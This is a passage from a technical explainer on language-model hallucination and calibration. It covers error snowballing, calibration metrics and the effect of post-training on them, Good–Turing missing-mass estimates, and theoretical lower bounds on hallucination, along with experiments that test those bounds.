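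Some of this follows from the definition, since an error repeated 15 times has no measured spread. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which hides some uncertainty. If a single-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 and one single-token alternative has 0.2, all 15 samples give the wrong answer 40% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 3.5% of the time at 1. Still, the errors are a problem. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

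Models often differ in the mistakes they make consistently. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, and trained a classifier on the activations of both. On a different set of questions from the one used in training, the classifier's AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 without the second model. A second model is less likely to help with a widespread misconception, because both models may have learned it from similar text.

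### When the model's output becomes its context

The pretraining loss averages over contexts from real text, but during generation the context gradually fills with the model's own tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A wrong token can lead to more wrong tokens because it can create a context that was rare in training, where the model's predictions are less reliable.

Errors can also spread in a second way, even if the model predicts well in every context. After writing that someone was born on 3 July, people usually write things that fit that date. A model that has output a wrong birthday will therefore tend to continue with the wrong age or star sign. Zhang and colleagues (2024) called this snowballing, and showed that models can produce text supporting early mistakes that they would label as false if asked separately.

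Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers from Qwen3 models, using Claude with web search to check each claim. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. It stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim, so difficult topics are less likely to explain the whole effect.

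The 8-billion-parameter model was more reliable than the smallest one after both supported and unsupported claims, although the title suggests that larger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model's ratio was higher because its improvement was greater after supported claims than after unsupported ones.

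Chakrabarti also tried to show that snowballing causes errors. After a false claim, the method changed the model's token probabilities to reduce the spread in its disagreement with a stronger model, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. However, the method lowers the probability of tokens on which the stronger model disagrees most, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. Snowballed errors were also harder to detect. Their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower than that of the false claims that started them, probably because the earlier text had made one continuation much more likely.

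Even a model that predicts perfectly can treat its own output as evidence about the world, a problem often called self-delusion, which Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described in a 2021 paper. Suppose that in a set of transcripts, a person who knows which of two boxes holds a prize names that box, and the prize is in box A half of the time. A model that matches these transcripts perfectly outputs "box A" half of the time. Once it has done so, it assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in box A, because the person in the transcripts was always right.

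In a new game, however, the model has no information about the prize and chooses at random. Its later predictions still treat the choice as if it came from someone who had that information. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's outputs as actions, which can have consequences but are not evidence of hidden facts. Ordinary next-token prediction does not make this distinction, because a token in the context affects later predictions in the same way whoever wrote it.

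The model's output can also become more or less varied as a text goes on. Braverman and colleagues reported in 2020 that the entropy of generated text drifts upwards with length. If q matched p exactly, the average surprisal would be the same on generated and real text. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, it was about 2.5 nats per token on human text and 3.1 on text from pure sampling. On greedily decoded text it was only 0.4, because each repetition of a phrase made another more likely.

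Low loss does not rule this out. For a text of T tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and a divergence of at most ε nats per token, Ahmed and Singh give Braverman and colleagues' bound on the difference between the cross-entropy on real text and the entropy of the model's own text:

$$|H(p,q)-H(q)| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\big(T\log M+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

With 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a total divergence of only 0.01 nats, the bound still allows a difference of about 1,500 nats, or 1.5 nats per token. The actual difference can be much smaller than this worst case.

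Ahmed and Singh's decoding method is meant to correct the drift. For each plausible next token, it estimates the entropy, H, of the few tokens that would follow, and multiplies the token's probability by e^(−αH). They choose α so that the average entropy of this look-ahead matches the average for real text. A ChatGPT-5 judge preferred the resulting stories to those of a rival truncation method 58% of the time. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was 85%. If there were 82 questions, that is five more correct answers than with greedy decoding. None of the tests measured factual recall, and text with the right entropy can still contain factual errors.

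### Does accuracy have to decay with length?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has popularised a simple argument that long answers from language models must go wrong. If each token has a probability e of being an error, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.01, only 0.7% of 500-token answers would be free of errors.

By the chain rule, the exact probability is

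$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

where e_t is the probability of an error at token t when all the earlier tokens are right. This reduces to (1 − e)^n only if every token carries the same risk. In a biography, the risk is concentrated in names, dates and other specific details, and there are few ways for the rest of a sentence to be false. If a 500-token answer contains ten risky tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, it is entirely correct 90% of the time.

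The usual argument also treats errors as independent, which snowballing contradicts. For a given average error rate, snowballing slows the decay, because the errors cluster in fewer answers. In Chakrabarti's results for the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim is false 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% of the time after a false one. If these rates held throughout, 37% of claims would be false in the long run, and about 3% of ten-claim answers would contain no false claims, compared with about 1% if errors were independent at the same average rate.

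The bound that the KL divergence places on the error mass has the same exponential form, but it describes the worst case that the loss allows. If the source is error-free and the divergence is d nats per token, a text of n tokens is free of errors with a probability of at least e^(−dn), where e is now the base of natural logarithms.

The argument's other assumption is that errors cannot be corrected. This is reasonable if the aim is a text with no false statement anywhere, since a later correction does not erase the earlier sentence. It is wrong if only the final answer matters. Suppose a model working through a calculation makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step, and notices and repairs an existing error with probability 0.1. In the long run, the calculation is on the right track with probability

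$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.01} \approx 0.91$$

however many steps it takes. If the probability of repair is zero, the chance of being right falls towards zero as the calculation gets longer. Repair is easier in mathematics, where a model can redo a sum or check that two results agree, than for an unknown birthday, where thinking for longer does not supply the missing date.

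## Calibration: when the model's probabilities match frequencies

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days for which she forecast t. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this test in 1982. Suppose it rains on 30% of the days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is calibrated, even though she uses no information about that day's weather.

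Two other forecasters work in the same town. One announces a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of the days and a 10% chance on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The other announces 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | Yes | 0.61 |
| 90% or 10% | Yes | 0.33 |
| 80% before wet days, 20% before dry days | No | 0.22 |

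The third forecaster has the lowest loss but fails Dawid's test, because it always rains after she announces 80%. Changing her 80% to 100% and her 20% to zero would reduce her loss to zero. No such relabelling would lower the other two forecasters' losses.

The earlier model, which gives all 365 birthdays the same probability, is like the first forecaster. If birthdays fall evenly across the year, each date is right for one person in 365, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though its answers are nearly always wrong.

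### Tokens, answers and meanings

If a model's next-token probabilities are calibrated, then among all the positions in real text where it gives some token a probability of, say, 70%, that token comes next 70% of the time. This doesn't show whether the model's confidence in a complete answer is right.

One can also compare the probability of a complete answer with how often that exact string occurs. But the probability of an answer can be split among several wordings. Suppose a model asked to name the capital of France gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.15 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.05 to "Lyon". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, although the answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.95.

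Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. They sample 50 answers to a question and take the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the answer is a single token with only one meaning, so all of these tests are equivalent. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) thought it crucial to show the model the options first. Otherwise, the probability of a single right answer would be split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

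### Expected calibration error

To summarise calibration in one number, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

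Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% right, and answers another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 45% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

A model can predict poorly and still have an ECE of zero. For example, a forecaster who always announces 30% scores zero if the event happens 30% of the time. An overconfident model's ECE is at most its share of wrong answers, and it reaches that maximum when the model assigns every answer a probability of 100%.

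ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. If a model gives 0.5 to every claim in a set and half of them are true, its ECE is zero. If the true claims then move to 0.501 and the false ones to 0.499, and a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the ECE rises to about 0.5. Theorists therefore tend to prefer smoother measures.

### Why cross-entropy training produces calibration

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss would be calibrated. Real models don't reach it, so this doesn't explain why a model that still differs from the distribution its training data came from should be calibrated.

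Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by replacing 70% with 60% on those questions. For yes-or-no predictions, this would save an average of 0.023 nats per question. The change requires no new knowledge about any question, so if it would still lower the loss after training, training has missed an easy improvement.

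Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a formal version of this for yes-or-no predictions in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* In its simplest form, the theorem says that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its stated probabilities would lower its expected loss. The proof considers all the cases where the model states probability v. If the outcome occurs in a fraction v of them, v is already the best number to state, because the loss is proper. If it occurs in some other fraction, stating that fraction would lower the loss.

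A neural network may be unable to apply every function, however jagged, so the full theorem allows only gentle adjustments. Write t for the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)). An adjustment adds an amount to t that is never larger than 4 in either direction and never changes faster than t itself. Let G be the most that any such adjustment could reduce the cross-entropy. Then

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_w \mathbb{E}\big[(y - v)\,w(v)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{G/2}$$

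The left side is the smooth calibration error. Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and w ranges over all weightings between −1 and 1 that change no faster than v. If no gentle adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.0002 nats per prediction, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, G is at most four times a closely related calibration error.

Under the theorem, a model can be far from the best possible predictor, with a large KL divergence from its source, and still be calibrated, as long as relabelling its probabilities would not reduce that divergence.

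G is not always small, even for a model with the lowest loss in its class. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve. In their example, an event never happens when a measurement x is below −1, happens half of the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. The best S-curve is miscalibrated between −1 and 1 because it rises there, while the true frequency stays at 50%. Predicting 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

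Large neural networks are more likely to meet the condition, because a few extra layers can compute a gentle adjustment. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, training would probably have found it, or the developers would have added a layer. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, not a proof. The condition also has to hold for the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers, trained on small datasets until they fitted every example, were often badly overconfident on new images. Language models are mostly trained on each text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

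Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result from yes-or-no predictions to written answers. They prove that a model is calibrated on the most common meaning of its answers exactly when one type of change cannot lower its loss. This change raises or lowers the probability of every wording with that meaning by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence in that meaning.

A model that writes token by token has to start applying this factor at the first token. The network therefore needs some representation of how likely its answer is to be "Paris" before it generates the wording, though it doesn't need to represent whether Paris is right. If it has that representation, a small additional circuit is enough to make the change. This argument assumes that pretraining finds such changes. It leads to the testable prediction that calibration should hold for base models that answer directly, and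 may fail when a model works out its answer in writing, because the network can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance.

### The rescaling argument

Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration for their theorems on hallucination, which they derive from a single adjustment. They define T as the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, which they set at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible texts that contain errors.

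Now multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, and divide all probabilities by their new total so that they sum to one. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - q(T) + s\,q(T)\big)$$

The second term is the gain on texts in T, which make up a share p(T) of the source. The third is the cost of renormalising, which falls on every text. The derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = -\frac{p(T)}{s} + \frac{q(T)}{1 - q(T) + s\,q(T)}$$

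and at s = 1 this is q(T) − p(T). Its size is

$$\delta = |q(T) - p(T)|$$

If δ is not zero, some s other than 1 would lower the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. Suppose the texts in T have a total probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.7 in the source. The derivative is −0.1, so increasing s lowers the loss. The best value of s is about 1.56, which raises the model's total for T to 0.7 and lowers the loss by 0.022 nats per text.

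That reduction is tiny compared with a real model's divergence over a whole document. The argument therefore depends on the rescaling being easy for the network to learn, and Kalai and colleagues restrict the argument to models powerful enough to approximate the rescaling. A model that writes token by token must have some estimate, from the first token, of how likely the finished text is to belong to T, which is similar to the requirement in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory.

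In the weather example, δ is like taking all the days with a forecast above one threshold and checking that the model's total for them is right. This is a much weaker test than Dawid's, and weaker than requiring a low ECE. Within T, a model can give some texts far too much probability and others far too little without changing δ. A model that has learned nothing about language and gives every plausible text the same probability also has a δ of zero, because every text falls below the threshold and T is empty.

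The earlier model that outputs falsehoods 99% of the time can have a large δ or a δ of zero, depending on how it distributes that 99%. Suppose every true text in the source stays above the threshold. If the model spreads the 99% evenly over all the plausible errors, T contains only true texts, which have a total probability of 0.01 under the model and 1 in the source, so δ is 0.99. If the model puts all 99% on one falsehood, that falsehood is also in T, so both totals are 1 and δ is zero. Dawid's test would immediately show miscalibration in the second case, because the model gives a probability of 99% to a text that never occurs.

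One can estimate δ without knowing which texts are true, by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own texts above it.

### Measurements before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the options were lettered. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration considerably worse. Models that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed this on several tests.

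OpenAI reported a similar change for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions with options A to D, the pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint the histograms. Calibration also varied greatly between models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

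Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared more recent base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.07 | 69% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.06 | 79% | 0.11 |
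| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.04 | 73% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.06 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.10 | 74% | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B had about the worst calibration error possible for its accuracy, as one would expect if it gave nearly 100% probability to whichever option it chose. The chat format accounts for little of the change. Post-training raised the ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points even when the models were prompted like base models, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7.

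Much of this overconfidence is easy to remove. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 post-trained models on medical entrance-exam questions. Before correction, the ECE was 21 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 50 for Gemma 3 4B. They chose one temperature for each model to bring its probabilities closer to those of its base version. This cut the average ECE to about 5 points. Changing the temperature does not affect which option has the highest probability, so the corrected models gave the same answers as before.

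Nakkiran and colleagues made the largest set of measurements on open-ended questions, running more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. On mostly competition-level mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.017 for short answers and 0.031 for single-sentence answers, while the post-trained version had errors of 0.947 and 0.507.

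An error of 0.947 means that the model's most common short answer was wrong on about 95% or more of the problems, and that the model gave that answer almost every time. These problems are hard to solve without writing out steps. With written reasoning, the post-trained model's error fell to 0.126, while the base model's rose to 0.203.

Written reasoning tended to make base models underconfident. If 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest end in different wrong answers, the most common answer is almost always right, but the measured confidence is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Where the add-ons predicted this poorly, the models tended to be poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts.

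The theory also implies that instruction tuning should harm calibration less than later stages, because it still minimises cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and only the one trained on preferences was badly miscalibrated. But *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that all the post-training methods used for another model, Olmo2, made calibration worse. It used a different measure of confidence, so the two results are hard to compare, and each covers a single family of models.

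Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated to the source text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar birthday would depart from a source full of dates, so δ could be large. The post-trained models in these measurements depart in a different way. They are overconfident, putting more probability on one answer whether or not it is right, which does nothing to prevent false statements.

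### Open-ended answers and rare facts

The multiple-choice results are weak evidence about cases where a model has to produce the answer itself. Tan and colleagues measured confidence in a free-form answer as the average probability of its tokens. Three post-trained models had an ECE of 0.17–0.34 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.44–0.56 on Natural Questions, which draws on real search queries. When the base versions scored the same answers, the ECE fell to 0.03–0.11 on TriviaQA but was still 0.23–0.32 on Natural Questions.

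This doesn't show that the base models' next-token probabilities were wrong. Averaging over tokens inflates confidence, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict. If a model gives "Marie" a probability of 0.4 and then "Curie" 1.0, the average is 0.7, but the probability of the full name is 0.4. The base models were also scoring text that another model had written. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that base-model scores of this kind did worse than self-consistency for all five Qwen3 models it tested.

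Calibrated token probabilities also don't ensure that a model can state its confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same models for a percentage on each option in turn. The base models' stated percentages had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for their answer probabilities. This is a problem for Wagner and Abend's suggestion of having a model write out its probabilities, at least for base models. The post-trained versions did worse, with an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71. They also gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence, depending on the method, when it appeared as their own than when the user had supplied it.

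There is less evidence on rare facts. *BAS* (2026) reports that several models' confidence on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, typically had an ECE of 60 to 90 points before correction. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found base models well calibrated on SimpleQA. This is the best evidence that calibration can extend to obscure facts, though it concerns only the most common answer to each question.

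Their method also cannot measure very low confidence. If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, its true confidence in each is 0.3%. But at least two of 50 sampled dates will match 97% of the time, so the measured confidence will usually be 4% or more. A discrepancy of four points barely affects the average error over a set of trivia questions, but testing whether the model spreads its probability correctly over hundreds of possible birthdays would need far more samples.

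Averages can also hide errors about rare facts. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers about both famous and obscure people, but is right 90% of the time about the famous and 70% about the obscure. On a test with equal numbers of each, the model's ECE is zero. Training would correct these errors only if the network could tell the two groups apart and adjust its confidence separately for each. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that to be easy for separate test sets, whose questions look different. It is harder for two people with equally ordinary names, one of whom appears in the training data many times and the other only once.

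## Facts seen once and the first lower bound on hallucination

A training set never contains everything its source could have produced. The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn from the source is not in the training set. We can't observe it directly, but we can estimate it by counting the items that appear exactly once in the training set.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give those of three different people who aren't famous. Those last three birthdays each appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/10. About 30% of further documents from this source should give a birthday not among the five already seen.

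To see why, set aside one of the ten documents at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. The other nine lack its fact only if that fact is a singleton, which happens three times in ten. In general, if fact i has probability p_i in the source, the expected share of singletons among N documents is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

This is exactly the expected missing mass after N − 1 documents, and one more document lowers it by at most 1/N.

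I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing. It doesn't require knowing how many facts the source contains or how common each one is. Under a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, the estimate from a million documents is within about 0.006 of the missing mass with 99% probability. For ten documents, the same guarantee allows an error larger than 1, so the 30% above is only an illustration.

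The documents must be independent draws from the source, and removing duplicates breaks this condition. Deduplicating the ten documents would leave five, each with a fact seen only once, and the estimate would rise to 100% although the source had not changed. Kalai and Vempala mention deduplication as one reason a fact might appear only once in a corpus that covers most of the web. They add that in many natural distributions a constant fraction of the distinct items appear once, however large the sample. The Good–Turing estimate can still fall as a corpus grows, though, because it divides by the number of documents rather than the number of distinct items.

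### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a lower bound on hallucination that holds for any training algorithm and any architecture, even with error-free data. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, which can't be determined from anything else in the training data. In their simplified setting, each document contains at most one claim, and the model generates documents without a prompt.

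In this setting, a world specifies which plausible claims are true and how often documents state each one. The world is drawn at random before training. The developers then sample n documents from it, and the proof averages over all the worlds that could have produced those documents.

True claims are also sparse. Suppose there are a trillion plausible claims, of which one million are true. Two million training documents state 700,000 of the true ones. The other 300,000 have a total probability of 20% under the source distribution, so the missing mass is 0.2.

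The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training documents, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. In the example, each unseen claim has about a three in ten million chance of being true.

Finally, to measure calibration, Kalai and Vempala group claims to which the model gives similar probabilities, and replace each claim's frequency in the source with its group's average. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between this averaged distribution and the model's distribution. This measure is stricter than δ, which uses a single threshold.

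Since the training documents contain only true claims, every false claim is unseen. If U is the set of unseen claims and F the set of true ones, the error mass is therefore

$$q(E) = q(U) - q(U\cap F)$$

A calibrated model must have q(U) of about 0.2, because about 20% of the claims the source produces are unseen. Giving some seen and unseen claims the same probability could move probability between them, since calibration only requires the group's average to be right. But this would move less than a millionth of the probability on average, because the unseen claims are so numerous and each is so improbable.

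The model also cannot concentrate its 0.2 on the true claims, because every unseen claim has the same small chance of being true. However the model divides the 0.2, on average only about three ten-millionths of it goes to true claims, and the rest is hallucination.

With at least 99% probability, the result is

$$q(E) \ge \mathrm{sr} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|E|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

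where sr is the singleton rate, the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of documents. (Kalai and Vempala call these facts monofacts.) The factor of 300 is the price of turning an average over possible worlds into a 99% guarantee. If the singleton rate in the example is 0.20, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.5% of the time.

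A model that only repeated its training documents would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because such a model is miscalibrated by at least 0.2. It gives seen claims a total probability of 1, but they make up only 80% of the source.

No general bound could be much higher than this one. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen claims and the remaining probability evenly over the seen ones. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

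The bound holds separately for each kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about people's lunches state something that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it wrote. The 50% is a guess used to illustrate the theorem.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

People mostly use language models by asking questions, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover both. In their version, each question c has a set of possible answers, and chance picks the correct one, with all answers equally likely and no connection between questions. The training data contain either this answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that appears exactly once with an answer, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least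 99% probability, any training algorithm produces a model with

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound depends heavily on N:

| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound on errors |
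|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.417 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |

Even with δ = 0, the bound stays below zero until the training set has about 330,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most 0.212 with a million examples and 0.201 with a hundred million. For large training sets, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

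The key step in the proof is that the training data contain no information about the answer to an unseen question, so we can treat the answer as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever probabilities the model gives the 365 dates, the date picked will have had a probability of at most 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues apply this idea to a classifier built from the model. The ln N term allows for a lucky guess on a single very common question. With a million examples, any answered question that made up more than 0.002% of the source would almost certainly have appeared in the training data.

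The 20% in this example is a share of training examples, not of people. In the sample of ten documents, three of the five people are singletons, but they account for only 30% of the documents. The error rate in the theorem likewise weights each question by how often it comes up. A test that picked people at random from a population register could produce a far higher error rate, because most of them might never appear in the training data.

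The theorem also resolves the puzzle of how minimising cross-entropy on true text can lead to false statements when a perfect fit would make none. Suppose unseen people account for 20% of birthday questions and the source always answers. The lowest average divergence from the source that any algorithm can achieve is then

$$0.2 \times \ln 365 \approx 1.18 \text{ nats per question}$$

The model that achieves this divergence spreads its probability evenly over the dates for every unseen person, and a sampled answer is wrong 19.9% of the time. Lowering the divergence further would require information that is not in the training data.

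Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the bound, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as the source does. A model that answered every seen question correctly and abstained on every unseen one would make no errors, but its δ would be about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate in the formula.

The theorem assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

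### Why giving up calibration is not enough

A developer might conclude that a model can avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this alone does not help. They define innovation as giving any probability to a statement outside the training data. Keeping Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are sparse and that unseen ones are equally likely to be true, they prove that a model which innovates also hallucinates, with probability at least

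$$1-\frac{K}{|U|}$$

where K is the largest number of facts the world can contain. With one million facts and a trillion plausible statements, the exception has a probability of about one in a million. The proof takes any unseen statement that the model might output and notes that its chance of being true is at most K/|U|. Calibration plays no part in it.

Because softmax gives every text a positive probability, every ordinary language model innovates in this sense, so the amount of innovation is more informative. Das and Srivastava show that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

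$$q(E) \ge q(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\gamma|U|}\right)$$

In the example, one can be 99% sure that at least 99.99% of the probability a model gives to new statements falls on false ones. If the model spreads this probability widely, nearly all of it falls on false statements because true ones are so rare. If it concentrates the probability on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

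A model that outputs new statements 40% of the time therefore hallucinates almost 40% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability from new statements to statements in the training data, which can include abstentions.

Without the assumption that unseen claims have equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows, and in the trillion-claim example it becomes empty at about a million documents. This left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava close this gap with their bound based on innovation, which does not depend on corpus size. However, restating it in terms of missing mass divides that mass by K + 1, so 0.2 becomes 0.0000002. The bound is strong when one knows how often a model produces new statements, but it gives almost no information about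 how often a calibrated model must do so.

### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data where they could control the singleton rate. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that later published it.) They repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which makes a few facts very common and leaves many rare, and sampled training examples from the result. Changing the shape of the distribution changed how many facts appeared once.

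In their simplest experiments, each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained bigram models on 10,000 such lists and had each model generate 10,000 more. Such a model can follow a genre with the year of any film in that genre. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

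At a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% is consistent with the theorem only if miscalibration is about 0.5 or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. Their results therefore support a link between singletons and hallucination, but not the claim that the two rates are equal. They also report that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and data.

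Next they deliberately made the models miscalibrated while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In one set of bigram experiments, they counted the item pairs a second time in 312 of the 5,000 training examples, about 6%. This sometimes halved the hallucination rate. The effect disappeared as the share of examples counted twice approached 100%, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

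Miao and Kearns also tested the idea with neural networks, fine-tuning two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 made-up biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer, and singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again hallucinated less and learned faster when the singleton rate was lower. In a test with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they took a random 5% of the examples and repeated them ten times towards the end of training. This lowered the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%, while its errors on direct questions, such as someone's birthday, stayed about the same as before the repetition. Without the repetition, those errors kept falling slowly, but hallucination remained higher.

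The 40% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots. T5 has separate networks for reading and writing, while GPT-2, like most large language models today, uses a single network to predict the next token. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination. Repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect.

The repetition probably works by concentrating the models' output on facts they know well. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too often. This may be acceptable to someone who wants a random true biography, but repetition adds no information about people whose biographies were not repeated. It could also make general rules harder to learn, but their experiments did not test this.

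### When unseen facts are guessable

Regularity fails whenever the training data make some unseen claims more plausible than others. Kalai and Vempala note that a person who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, so a model can learn the pattern and hallucinate less. Arithmetic is an extreme case, because a model that has learned the rules can state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. The theorem excludes such facts.

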